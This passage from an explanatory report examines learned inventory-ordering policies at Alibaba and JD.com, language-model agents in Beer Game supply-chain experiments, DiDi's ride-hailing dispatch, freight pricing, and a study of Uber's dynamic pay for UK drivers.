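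Suppose these five inputs are 150, 130, 180, 160 and 1, and the network outputs the coefficients 0.2, 0.1, 1.0, 0.8 and 10. The target is 30 + 13 + 180 + 128 + 10, or 361 units. With 290 units on hand and on the way, the software orders 71. A planner can see at once that the short-term forecast accounts for half of the target.

This still doesn't explain why the network gave the forecast a coefficient of 1.0 instead of 0.5. The network also uses the current stock to choose the coefficients, so ten more units on the shelf might not reduce the order by ten. Xie and colleagues expect the target to depend mostly on demand, but they acknowledge that the network could learn to undo the base-stock form. A planner can test how stock affects the order for any product by changing the stock figure and running the network again.

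The form also made training easier. In one of Alibaba's offline tests, the same training method without the form led to products being out of stock on a share of days 10 percentage points higher, and to goods being held six days longer. Amazon has since taken a similar approach. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) builds known properties of good ordering rules into the network, partly to make its policies easier to interpret.

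Alibaba's evidence from live use has three parts:

- **July 2024 pilot:** Stock-outs fell by 0.83% and goods spent 9.53 fewer days in stock, compared with the trend for other imported products. But Alibaba had picked products with serious problems, and such products might have improved anyway.
- **April 2025 rollout:** Goods spent one day less in stock for imported products and two days less for domestic ones, with no clear change in stock-outs. The comparison is with a simulation of the old software.
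- **Summer 2025:** Imported goods spent 20% less time in stock than a year earlier. Nothing in this comparison separates the policy from other changes during the year.

Alibaba estimates that the April improvement would reduce an inventory worth 5 billion yuan by 350 million, or 7%. The annual saving is much smaller, at 13.3 million yuan, because it includes only the cost of the capital tied up in that stock.

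### JD.com's trial and a simple formula

JD.com, another Chinese online retailer, tested a smaller model on 331 snack products in September 2025. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025, *ORPR*), some of whom work at JD.com, first used an optimisation model to calculate good orders for past situations. They then trained a neural network to imitate these orders and refined it with reinforcement learning.

Products ordered by the learned policy spent 5.27 fewer days in storage than similar products under the old system. Their holding costs were 30% lower, and the share of days they were available was 2.29% higher. Managers had chosen products whose automatic orders people rarely changed, so the two groups could have differed from the start. Correcting for differences between the groups a year earlier reduced the gain in availability to 0.47%, but time in storage was still 4.07 days shorter.

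An offline test on 5,319 snack products suggests that much of the benefit does not require a learned policy. All the methods below used the same demand forecasts, and the costs are in disguised units.

| Method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| JD.com's existing system | 3,491 |
| Base-stock formula, normal demand | 3,382 |
| Base-stock formula, gamma-distributed demand | 3,248 |
| Learned policy | 3,153 |

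The gamma distribution allows for occasional very high demand. Switching to that formula achieved about 70% of the learned policy's saving, and a planner could recompute the formula's orders in a spreadsheet. The comparison is not conclusive, because the existing system may have had to follow business rules that the formula ignores.

Related software decides which products to keep in local warehouses. In *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025), a learned ranking covered every item in 58.83% of customer orders, while another of the new algorithms reached 58.56%.

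These results don't show which retailer has the best policy, because each company compares its policy with its own previous system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) points out that the field has no standard public benchmark.

### What a planner can still check

Alibaba has a million combinations, too many for planners to read every order. Programs can check each order against the constraints and rerun the network to confirm its output, but neither check shows that the order was sensible.

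Planners can judge a policy's overall results more easily than its individual orders. Alibaba tracks the stock-out rate, which is the share of days that end with a product out of stock, and turnover time, which is average stock divided by average daily sales. A product with 600 units in stock that sells 20 a day has a turnover time of 30 days. Planners need both numbers because a policy can always improve one by worsening the other. In the offline tests, Alibaba treated a drop of one percentage point in the stock-out rate as worth about two extra days of turnover time. That weighting is a business decision, and planners can question it without understanding the neural network.

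Averages can hide problems with some products. In April 2025, turnover time fell by about four days for Alibaba's best-selling domestic products but by less than a day for the slowest-selling products. Waste also needs to be measured separately, because JD.com's trial included cakes and pastries, yet its three main measures did not show spoilage separately.

Planners also need to know what would have happened under another policy. Amazon's control groups show this directly. By April 2025, Alibaba was using its policy to order all imported products and 87% of domestic ones, so it had to simulate the old software for comparison. A retailer can keep measuring the difference by leaving a small random group of products on a simple rule, though orders for that group will be somewhat worse.

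### Demand outside the history

If demand suddenly triples for the earlier product, which sells 20 units a day and has a target of 318, those units will last just over five days even if they are all on the shelf. An order placed on the first day takes seven days to arrive, so the retailer loses at least 100 sales whichever policy it uses. A learned policy can then make matters worse if low sales from the empty shelf reduce its demand estimate, or if it keeps ordering for the surge after it has ended.

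Historical tests provide little evidence about such events. The backtest by Andaz and colleagues ended on 1 February 2020, just before the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted shopping in most of the world. A larger sample of products would not have helped much. Madeka and colleagues prove that using four times as many products halves the possible sampling error in replay, but their proof assumes that products vary independently. A pandemic affects all products at once, so 80,000 sales histories may contain only one example of a pandemic, or none.

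Alibaba aims to retrain its policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. A surge in demand changes the policy's inputs immediately, but the network responds to inputs in the same way until it is next retrained. If that happens 45 days after the surge began, half of the training data will be from before the surge. Data from the surge then stays in the 90-day window for up to 90 days after the surge ends.

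JD.com documented a milder case involving a major sales promotion. Zhao, Yu and colleagues found in an offline test that their policy was too cautious, because most of its training examples came from ordinary days. They then trained it further on a small set of orders chosen by experts, who had built up stock before the rush.

| Policy during the promotion | Stock-out cost compared with the existing system | Total cost compared with the existing system |
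|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −14.7% | −10.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | −14.0% | −9.9% |
| With reinforcement learning and expert orders | −17.6% | −11.2% |

The experts' orders improved on imitation here, but reinforcement learning alone did not. However, JD.com knew the date of the promotion in advance, and its experts had dealt with similar events. In an unforeseen shock, people would have to make good decisions before a policy could learn from them.

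Alibaba faced a shock of that kind on the supply side. According to Xie and colleagues, its earlier reinforcement-learning system mainly dealt with suppliers that delivered only part of an order during pandemic shortages. Scientists had to group similar products and train a separate model for each group, and the system covered only part of the product range.

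## Language-model agents that place orders

A language-model agent needs no training on past orders, so it might handle unfamiliar events better than a trained ordering policy. Most of the evidence on how well such agents order comes from the Beer Game, a classroom simulation.

### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

Four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week, every player ships what it can to the stage below and decides how many cases of beer to order from the stage above, except the factory, which orders its own production. Orders and shipments take time to arrive. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In a typical version, a case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The team tries to keep the total cost low.

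Many players forget about beer that they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a wholesaler needs 12 more cases and orders them. Nothing arrives the next week, so it orders 12 again, and again the week after. It ends up with 36 cases, and the distributor, after three large orders, may already have ordered even more from the factory. This growth in order swings from one stage to the next is called the bullwhip effect.

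The effect does not require any mistakes. Suppose a retailer follows a base-stock policy with a target of L periods of average demand, and calculates the average from the last p periods. Each period it replaces what it sold and adjusts for the change in the average:

order = latest demand + L × (latest demand − demand p periods earlier) / p

If L is 2 and p is 5, the order is 1.4 times the latest demand minus 0.4 times the demand five periods earlier. If demand is independent across periods, the variance of orders is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times the variance of demand. Frank Chen, David Simchi-Levi and two colleagues published the general formula for this ratio, 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p², in 2000.

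Multiplying the factor for two stages gives growth of about 4.5 times. If the wholesaler follows the same rule, the exact figure is 5.1, because the retailer's orders are not independent of each other. A 20-period average would reduce the growth to 1.22 times per stage but would respond more slowly to a lasting change in demand. A planner could recompute every order and find no error, much as in the unstable price loop on the grid, so the bullwhip effect alone doesn't show that an agent reasons badly.

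### Agents against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a separate language-model agent. Each agent saw its stock, its backlog, the latest incoming order, and its last order and delivery, and had to return how many cases to order.

The researchers compared the agents with student teams at Georgia Tech. They also tested two forms of help, one that told every agent the current customer demand and one that capped each agent's spending. The table shows the average cost of a 20-week game in dollars.

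| Model | No help | Customer demand shared | Spending cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The best agents' costs were 80% lower than the student teams' average of $3,207, but four of the eleven teams did very badly and pulled up that average. The median team spent $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini spent without help, and the best team spent $696, less than the Qwen model spent without help.

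It is also unclear which Qwen model produced these results. Long and colleagues attribute them to Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, but their table of costs lists Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model not trained for reasoning. If the table is right, their best example does not support their conclusion that reasoning ability matters most.

The wording of the task also affected costs. When Long and colleagues replaced the goal of minimising total costs with a more specific one, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. In their table, GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22% and the Qwen model's by 70%, although they call the effect on more advanced models negligible. Anyone who wants to reproduce an agent's orders needs the exact prompt as well as the stock figures.

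Long and colleagues show that some agents can beat students, but they report no comparison with a standard ordering rule, so their results don't show whether a company would gain anything by using an agent instead of a spreadsheet formula.

### Different orders from the same start

Long and colleagues ran each agent system through the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical demand, prompt and starting stock, and got different results each time. Software with a fixed ordering rule would have placed the same orders in every run. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the cost as a share of its average.

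| Agent | Average cost | Worst run | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with extra training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the differences grew at each stage up the chain and over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this growth "agent bullwhip". The differences remained when customers bought exactly four cases every week. The runs start with identical stock, but once they differ in one order, their stocks differ too, so later differences combine new randomness with the effects of earlier orders.

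A simplified model in the paper shows how small errors grow. Each stage follows an ordering rule but makes random errors. An agent that orders three cases too many this week orders three fewer next week to compensate, so one error disturbs its supplier twice. The supplier then amplifies these swings as it does any other change in orders. If the lead time is two weeks and the forecast gives the latest order a weight of 20%, errors of equal size at every stage produce at least 28 times as much variance at the factory as at the retailer.

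Long and colleagues tried to make the runs more alike by asking the model for each order several times and using the most common answer. Neither 10 nor 100 answers per order made a noticeable difference. They conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy and keeps reproducing the same faulty reasoning. That explains why the orders are bad, but not why they differ. They may differ because two answers are almost equally common. If a model answers 8 in 35% of cases and 20 in 34%, even a vote among 100 answers will choose 8 only slightly more often than 20.

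Two other remedies worked better. In the 25-week games, the spending cap reduced Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%, and cut the variation between runs from 26% to 12%. Reinforcement learning on simulated demand reduced the average cost further, as the last row of the table shows. This training used one shared model for all four roles. Training a separate model for each role, on that role's own costs, gave worse results than no training.

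Long and colleagues attribute the difference to system-wide cost information. But in their best version, the training program also scored each order by the later costs of the agent that placed it. The benefit may come mainly from training one model on all four roles.

### Do the studies conflict?

A month earlier, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) reported what looks like a more favourable result in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. Their agents reproduced the bullwhip effect, but with less variance than people. Each arrangement of agents played 32 games of 20 weeks. Customers bought zero to eight cases a week, with each number equally likely, and the agents knew this.

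| Players | Median order variance | Mean order variance | Median with inventory data shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 39 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 29 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 58 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 31 | 11.9 |
| People, first study | 20.5 | 8,434 | 17.6 |
| People, second study | 30.9 | 1,148 | 19.8 |

The variance of customer demand in this game is 6.7, so the variance of the median agent's orders was about two to three and a half times as large. The medians for people are only somewhat higher than those for agents. The means differ enormously because a few people placed extreme orders.

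Jiang and colleagues measured how much orders vary from week to week within one game, whereas Long and colleagues measured how much the order for the same week differs between runs. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as an example with two hypothetical agents shows.

| | Orders in run 1 | Orders in run 2 | Swings within a game | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
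| Agent X | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | none | large |
| Agent Y | 5, 25, 5, 25 | 5, 25, 5, 25 | large | none |

The two studies also use different standards. Long and colleagues compare an agent with itself, while Jiang and colleagues compare it with people, who vary a great deal. In Long and colleagues' data, the student teams' costs have a standard deviation of about 90% of their average, even with the worst results excluded. An agent with a variation of 45% is therefore more consistent than a group of student teams, but far less consistent than a company would expect from ordering software.

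*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) found something similar in a wider range of tasks. The study repeated nine published experiments on business decisions, including a Beer Game experiment, with language models in place of people. The models often showed the same average effects as people, but the spread of their answers frequently didn't match. An agent can therefore share a typical person's bias without reproducing the behaviour of the few people who panic.

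Studies conflict on whether giving agents more information about the supply chain steadies their orders. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, showing agents the stock and backlog at other stages reduced order variance for all four models. Long and colleagues found that information about stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Their agents did not know the demand distribution and mostly ran on different models, which may explain the difference, but neither study isolates the cause.

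Jiang and colleagues tested a fixed rule, a base-stock policy whose target follows recent average demand. They found no statistically significant bullwhip effect (p = 0.37). This doesn't prove there was none, and the formula from 2000 predicts some bullwhip effect for rules of this type. But the result suggests that a simple rule can be at least as steady as an agent.

Newer models did better in both studies. GPT-5 mini's costs were 70% lower than GPT-4o mini's, and GPT-5's median order variance was 40% lower than GPT-4.1's, but GPT-5 still produced a clear bullwhip effect. When Jiang and colleagues put a single reasoning model at the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that agent's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. Neither study names a model newer than GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so they don't show how models released in 2026 would perform.

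### Biases in single orders

Some errors appear even without a supply chain. AIM-Bench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, includes the newsvendor problem, in which people tend to order too close to average demand. The benchmark measures this with an anchoring factor α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

For the shop in the previous section, average demand was 100 and the best order was 113. An agent with α = 0 would order 113, and one with α = 1 would ignore the profit margin and order 100. GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two descriptions of the same problem. GPT-4.1's score of 0.405 would mean an order of about 108. DeepSeek-V3's score of 1.375 would mean an order of about 95, which is below average demand even though the best order is above it. A prompt asking for more careful reflection reduced Qwen-2.5's score from 0.7 to 0.255.

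Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no anchoring but had the largest bullwhip effect of the five models in the benchmark's Beer Game. The standard deviation of its orders at one stage was 19 times that at the stage below, and 29 times in another comparison. (The formula above compares variances, so these ratios would have to be squared to match it.) A buyer who chose a model by its performance on single orders would have picked the one that did worst in a supply chain.

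Sharing information reduced the bullwhip effect for most models, but it also led GPT-4o to copy its partners' orders. GPT-4o's bullwhip score fell almost to zero because of this copying, not because it planned better.

### Written reasons, repeated runs and caps

A language-model agent can give a reason for every order. Suppose a wholesaler's agent has 6 cases in stock and 12 on the way, and the retailer orders 8. The agent orders 20 and writes that demand is rising and stock is low. Both statements may be true, but they would support an order of 10 or 30 equally well. In another run, the same agent might order 9 and point out that 12 cases are already on the way.

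Neither reason lets a planner predict other orders, so neither is an explanation. If the agent's stated reason is instead a target for the total of stock and incoming goods, 10 more cases on the way should reduce its order by 10. A planner can test this by changing only the number of cases on the way and rerunning the agent several times.

Jiang and colleagues did something similar with statistics. They asked their agents to reason step by step, but measured the agents' actual priorities by relating their orders to stock, incoming goods and other inputs. The agents consistently gave too little weight to incoming goods, a mistake people also make.

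Running an agent several times on the same figures can catch an unstable decision before the order reaches a supplier. If 20 runs give orders between 9 and 12 units, it hardly matters which one is used, but if they range from 9 to 40, a planner should look at the case. There is usually time for this because orders are rarely due within minutes. Repeated runs can't detect a consistent error, though. An agent that always orders average demand would pass, even though the best order size also depends on the profit margin.

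A fixed ordering rule can be used to cap an agent's orders. Suppose demand is steady at 10 cases a week and the agent may order at most 1.5 times what a base-stock rule would order. An agent that always orders the maximum buys 15 cases in the first week. The rule subtracts the five extra cases from its next order, so it would order only 5, which lowers the cap to 7.5. The excess eventually settles at about three cases. With a flat cap of 15 cases a week, the same agent would accumulate 125 unwanted cases in 25 weeks.

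The cap catches panic buying but not an agent that orders too little, so the software also needs a minimum. Because the cap is based on the old average, it may also block a justified order when demand really surges. A planner would then have to decide whether to lift it.

The spending cap in Long and colleagues' experiment was cruder. It limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand, which the experimenters knew in advance but a real company would have to forecast. Customers buy 184 cases in the standard 25-week game. If the budget covers 368 cases, an agent could still order 300 in one week.

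### Scoring how independently an agent works

Companies also need to know how often an agent acts without a person. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a score between 0 and 1:

autonomy = w₁ × (tasks the agent created / all tasks) + w₂ × (1 − tasks on which it consulted someone / all tasks)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If an agent carries out ten tasks, creates seven of them itself and consults someone on two, its score with equal weights is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.75. The score measures how much autonomy the agent exercised. A company could set a limit on the score and watch it for changes, but would have to decide by other means how much autonomy is safe.

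The formula also weights all tasks equally, so consulting a manager about a $100 order lowers the score as much as consulting one about a $1 million order. An agent could raise its score by splitting its work into more small tasks, without changing what it orders.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 Beer Games of ten weeks each, all with a locally run language model that they do not name. They varied the instructions for one agent at a time, from leaving every decision to a user through to acting entirely alone. The table shows the difference in an agent's cost between a score of 0 and a score of 1.

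| Stage | Average cost | Change in cost with full autonomy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

The experiment can't support their suggestion that stages far from the customer benefit from more autonomy, while those close to the customer need more oversight. The "user" was a function that approved every request, so consulting it could not improve a decision. Low autonomy may also have been a result of poor performance rather than its cause, because some of the instructions told agents to ask for help when they got stuck. A stuck agent would then have both a higher cost and a lower autonomy score.

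The games were also short. An order took at least four weeks to arrive, so orders placed in the last four weeks could not arrive before the game ended.

### From the game to real purchasing

There is much less evidence from real purchasing. Trumpler and colleagues mention one commercial example, Pactum AI, whose agents automate many of Walmart's supplier negotiations. They give no figures on how many contracts the agents concluded, how much Walmart saved or how often people stepped in.

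Negotiation involves real suppliers and real money, unlike simulation, but it is a different task from weekly ordering. It ends in a contract, and a person or a program can check the price, quantity and payment terms against the buyer's limits before anyone signs. That check can't show whether the supplier would have accepted a lower price. A buyer could estimate this by randomly assigning similar suppliers to the agent or to a human negotiator and comparing the terms, much as Amazon did with its trained ordering policy.

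An agent's success in negotiation would also be weak evidence about whether it avoids the instability seen in the Beer Game, where each order changes the stock on which the next one depends. Testing for that instability outside the simulation would require agents to reorder real stock for months, ideally at several stages of the same chain. The live systems at Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com use policies trained for ordering, not general-purpose language models, so their results can't substitute for such a test.

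## Automated matching and pricing of drivers and freight

Goods that a planner or an agent has ordered still need a vehicle, a driver and a price for the trip. Software makes similar decisions for freight and taxi passengers, but most of the published evidence is about passengers. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company that also operates in Brazil, has described its methods and field tests in several papers.

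### Matching a few seconds of orders at once

The simplest method is to send the nearest free driver to each new order. DiDi instead collects orders and free drivers for a few seconds and matches them together, as Qin, Tang and colleagues explain in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*. The software scores every possible pair of driver and order and looks for the set of matches with the highest total score.

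At first, the score depended only on pickup distance. The team left out the fare because, when orders outnumber drivers, a score based on fares would send drivers long distances to the most expensive orders and repeatedly leave short trips without a driver.

Matching by distance alone doesn't account for where a trip ends. *A Deep Value-network Based Approach for Multi-Driver Order Dispatching* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two passengers who would pay the same fare, one going to a busy area and the other to a quiet one. A driver who takes the second passenger will probably wait longer for the next trip. DiDi therefore uses reinforcement learning to estimate how much a driver in each location can expect to earn later.

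In an invented example, two drivers are free and two orders are open. The score of each driver-order match is the fare plus the change in location value, minus the cost of reaching the passenger.

| Pair | Fare | Change in location value | Pickup cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1, order X | $12 | −$1 | $1 | 10 |
| Driver 1, order Y | $7 | +$4 | $2 | 9 |
| Driver 2, order X | $12 | −$1 | $3 | 8 |
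| Driver 2, order Y | $7 | +$4 | $8 | 3 |

Taking the best pair first gives order X to driver 1 and leaves order Y for driver 2, for a total of 13. The best assignment gives Y to driver 1 and X to driver 2, for a total of 17. Both serve the same two orders, so the whole gain comes from shorter pickups. Driver 1 doesn't get the order that suits them best and earns $5 less on this trip. The software predicts that the better destination will make up for that, but the driver bears the loss if it doesn't.

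Location values matter more when drivers are scarce. If driver 1 were the only driver and order Y's destination were worth $2 more, the software would serve Y and leave the $12 order waiting.

Anyone can compare both assignments when there are only two drivers, but for hundreds of pairs a checker can use the same kind of proof as in a power market. In the two-driver example, driver 1 gets the number 9, driver 2 gets 7, order X gets 1 and order Y gets 0. No pair scores more than the sum of its two numbers. An assignment uses each driver and order at most once, so its total score can't exceed 9 + 7 + 1 + 0, or 17.

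There is also an explanation, which is that driver 1 would get order X if driver 2's score on it fell below 4. But this depends on driver 2's position, which driver 1 can't see.

### How the software learns what a location is worth

Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a version that DiDi adopted in a major international city in December 2021. Its score is:

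score = p × (w₁ × fare + w₂ × change in location value − w₃ × penalty)

Here p is the estimated probability that the trip will be completed, the penalty can reflect pickup distance or waiting time, and the weights w set how much each part counts. The software first rescales each part to between 0 and 1, so a real score is not in dollars.

Suppose the software values a driver's location at $50 and assigns the driver a $12 trip to a place it values at $44. If the trip goes ahead, the driver will have $12 plus a location worth $44, or $56. If someone cancels, the driver is still at a location worth $50. With an 80% chance of completion, the average is $54.80. The software moves its estimate of the first location's value a small part of the way towards this figure, say a tenth, to $50.48.

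The matching runs every two seconds, and the location values update every ten seconds. The values are stored in a table with one number per location, which is simpler than the neural network in DiDi's earlier version. A person can display the table as a map, but reproducing an old decision requires the table as it was at that moment.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that learning supplies only the location values, while a conventional solver still chooses the matches. An auditor with the scores could therefore verify the assignment, but not whether the location values were right.

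### Field tests of learned dispatch

Testing two dispatch methods side by side is difficult because drivers assigned by one may be unavailable to the other. DiDi therefore alternates between methods. In the 2022 study, it switched every three hours for two weeks in five cities. Drivers still began each period wherever the previous method had left them, which makes the methods harder to compare.

| Test | Cities | Change in driver income | Change in completion rate |
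|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2019 | one of several Chinese cities | +0.73% | +0.49% |
| Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues, 2022 | five, weighted average | +1.34% | +0.42% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 (next section) | three | +2.99% | +3.86% |

In 2022, driver income rose by 1.98% and 1.26% in the two largest cities but fell by 0.74% in one of the two small cities. The completion rate fell in both small cities. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that choosing the best immediate match already works well where drivers and passengers are sparse.

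They also report that a major performance measure improved by 5.35% after full deployment, compared with places that kept the old method. This is weaker evidence than the alternating test, since other changes in that city could have contributed.

### A neural network in place of the solver

In DiDi's newer software, described in *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one neural network replaces the predictions, the scoring formula and the solver. It reads 285 fields describing the orders, the drivers and the possible pairs. It then picks one pair, removes every other pair that shares the same driver or order, and picks again, which guarantees that no driver gets two orders.

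The network always picks the pair it rates highest, which is the procedure that reached only 13 in the example. It can still find the better assignment if it has learned to rate driver 1 lower on order X when driver 2 needs that order. But its ratings change after each pick, so a checker can't add them up to prove a limit on the total. When Liu and colleagues gave the network's first ratings to a conventional solver in a simulation of one city, the completion rate fell by 3.07%.

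A 14-day test in three cities with roughly 300 to 700 drivers online a day alternated hourly between the network and the existing system. A version that used the network's predictions but kept the old formula and solver was also tested.

| Version | Completion rate | Pickup time | Value of completed trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions, old solver | +1.93% | −4.85% | +1.49% |
| One network for everything | +3.86% | −1.84% | +2.97% |

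Half the gain in completed trips came from better predictions alone. The version that kept the solver also shortened pickups more, and its assignments were still easy to check.

If the network times out or returns a malformed answer, the old system takes over. This protects against technical failures, but not against valid assignments that are poor.

Another DiDi program, described by Liu, Wan and Lu (2026) in *EXHOLD*, delays some driver-order pairs in case better ones become available. During training, it gains a point for a completed trip and loses points for cancellations, with larger penalties when the passenger cancels. A separate rule limits how often it may delay pairs that would have led to completed trips. DiDi now uses the program throughout Brazil. In June 2026, the company tested a successor, described in *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026), in five Brazilian cities. The successor replaces the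 hand-set points with a reward learned from preference data, so managers can no longer read the priorities from a short list.

### How a freight quote is formed

In freight, a shipper is a company with goods to move, and a carrier is a trucking company. Shippers usually have contracts with carriers. *The end of 'set it and forget it' pricing* (2022) explains that a shipper's software first offers a load to the main carrier at the contract price. If that carrier refuses, the software tries backup carriers, usually at higher prices, and may then turn to the spot market, where the parties agree on a price for a single load.

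A broker or digital platform often mediates between shippers and carriers. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) models a broker that quotes a price to both the shipper and a carrier and learns from whether each accepts. *Coordinating Spot and Contract Supply in Freight Marketplaces* (2026) treats the carrier's side as a choice among possible prices, each with its own probability of acceptance.

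Suppose a platform has promised to move a load and must buy emergency transport for $1,600 if no carrier accepts its offer. An offer of $1,200 has a 70% chance of acceptance, so the expected cost is 0.7 × $1,200 + 0.3 × $1,600, or $1,320. The table compares three offers under different conditions.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Expected cost, emergency transport at $1,600 | Expected cost, emergency transport at $2,000 | Expected cost, time for a second offer |
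|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 30% | $1,420 | $1,700 | **$1,224** |
| $1,200 | 70% | **$1,320** | $1,440 | $1,236 |
| $1,300 | 90% | $1,330 | **$1,370** | $1,302 |

When trucks are scarce and emergency transport costs $2,000, the platform's best offer rises to $1,300. If the platform has time for a second offer, a refusal costs it only $1,320 on average, so its first offer is $1,000. This is similar to holding a battery's charge for a better price. The carrier sees only the offer and can't tell whether it is low because the trip is cheap, because the platform has time, or because the software predicts that this carrier will accept.

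A freight marketplace can set the shipper's price and the carrier's pay by different rules. *Posted Price versus Hybrid Mechanisms in Freight Transportation Marketplaces* (2021) models one mechanism for charging shippers and another for paying carriers, so knowing one price doesn't reveal the other.

### Prices that change the market they measure

Ride-hailing companies also raise prices when drivers are scarce, a practice called surge pricing. The higher fare immediately reduces requests and may attract more drivers a little later, which changes the data used to set the next price.

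Suppose a district normally has 100 requests and 60 free drivers in each ten-minute interval. Every 1% increase in the fare removes one request immediately and brings in one more driver in the next interval. The software sets the fare to balance requests with the drivers already there.

| Interval | Free drivers | Fare increase | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40% | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
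| 3 | 60 | 40% | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 0% | 100 |

Each fare is correct for its own interval, but the cycle never ends. A driver who arrives because of the 40% increase always finds the normal fare. A steady 20% increase would balance 80 requests with 80 drivers. The software could reach that fare by moving only halfway towards the balancing level, which also worked best in the grid's price loop. However, 20 passengers would go without a driver in the first interval.

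Freight prices can form similar feedback loops. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates 50 shippers and 20 carriers over 30 days, with a language model or a simpler algorithm choosing carriers for each shipper. A carrier that turns loads away raises its price, which should send some shippers elsewhere and spread the loads out. But only carriers that serve loads receive reviews, so popular carriers also build reputations that attract more business, which concentrates the loads.

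When a carrier refuses a load, the load goes to the next carrier on the shipper's list of three. If the first two are full, a single load can raise both carriers' prices.

### What drivers and passengers can see

The most detailed independent evidence on drivers' pay comes from the United Kingdom. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers used their legal right to request their own data, with help from Worker Info Exchange, which represents gig workers.

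Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In 2023, it began calculating the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using location, time, the probability of cancellation and factors it doesn't disclose. It also removed passengers' fares from drivers' earnings reports, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
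|---|---|---|
| Uber's average share of a fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share | 25% | 29% |
| Driver's pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Among 114 drivers who worked throughout both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Hourly pay is adjusted for inflation and measured before deducting fuel, insurance or other costs.

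Uber said its share had been stable for years, and the unchanged average supports this. But an average over trips doesn't show how much of the total fares Uber keeps. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £50. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £15 of the £60. If it takes 10% of the first fare and 40% of the second, its average share is still 25%, but it keeps £21. Binns and colleagues found that Uber took larger shares of more expensive trips. The amount it kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes much of the pandemic.

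They also tested whether drivers could still predict their pay. The test used a statistical model trained on one year's trips to predict pay for the next. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The model scored 0.84 for 2022 when trained on 2021 trips, but −54 for 2023 when trained on 2022 trips.

The collapse followed the introduction of the new pricing, but Binns and colleagues don't claim to have isolated its cause, and their table gives reason for caution. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, so older patterns had not disappeared. Uber also changed its records in February 2022, which may have affected the model trained on that year. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 for 2024, so pay became predictable again, at least for someone with data from many drivers.

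The drivers in the study volunteered and may have had more problems with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 UK drivers. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed, so the study can't show how much of the fall in pay the new pricing caused. Uber has since begun showing drivers its average share each week, but not its share of each trip.

Worker Info Exchange International has taken the dispute to court in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports the organisation's unproven allegation that affected UK drivers lost an average of £5,300 a year.

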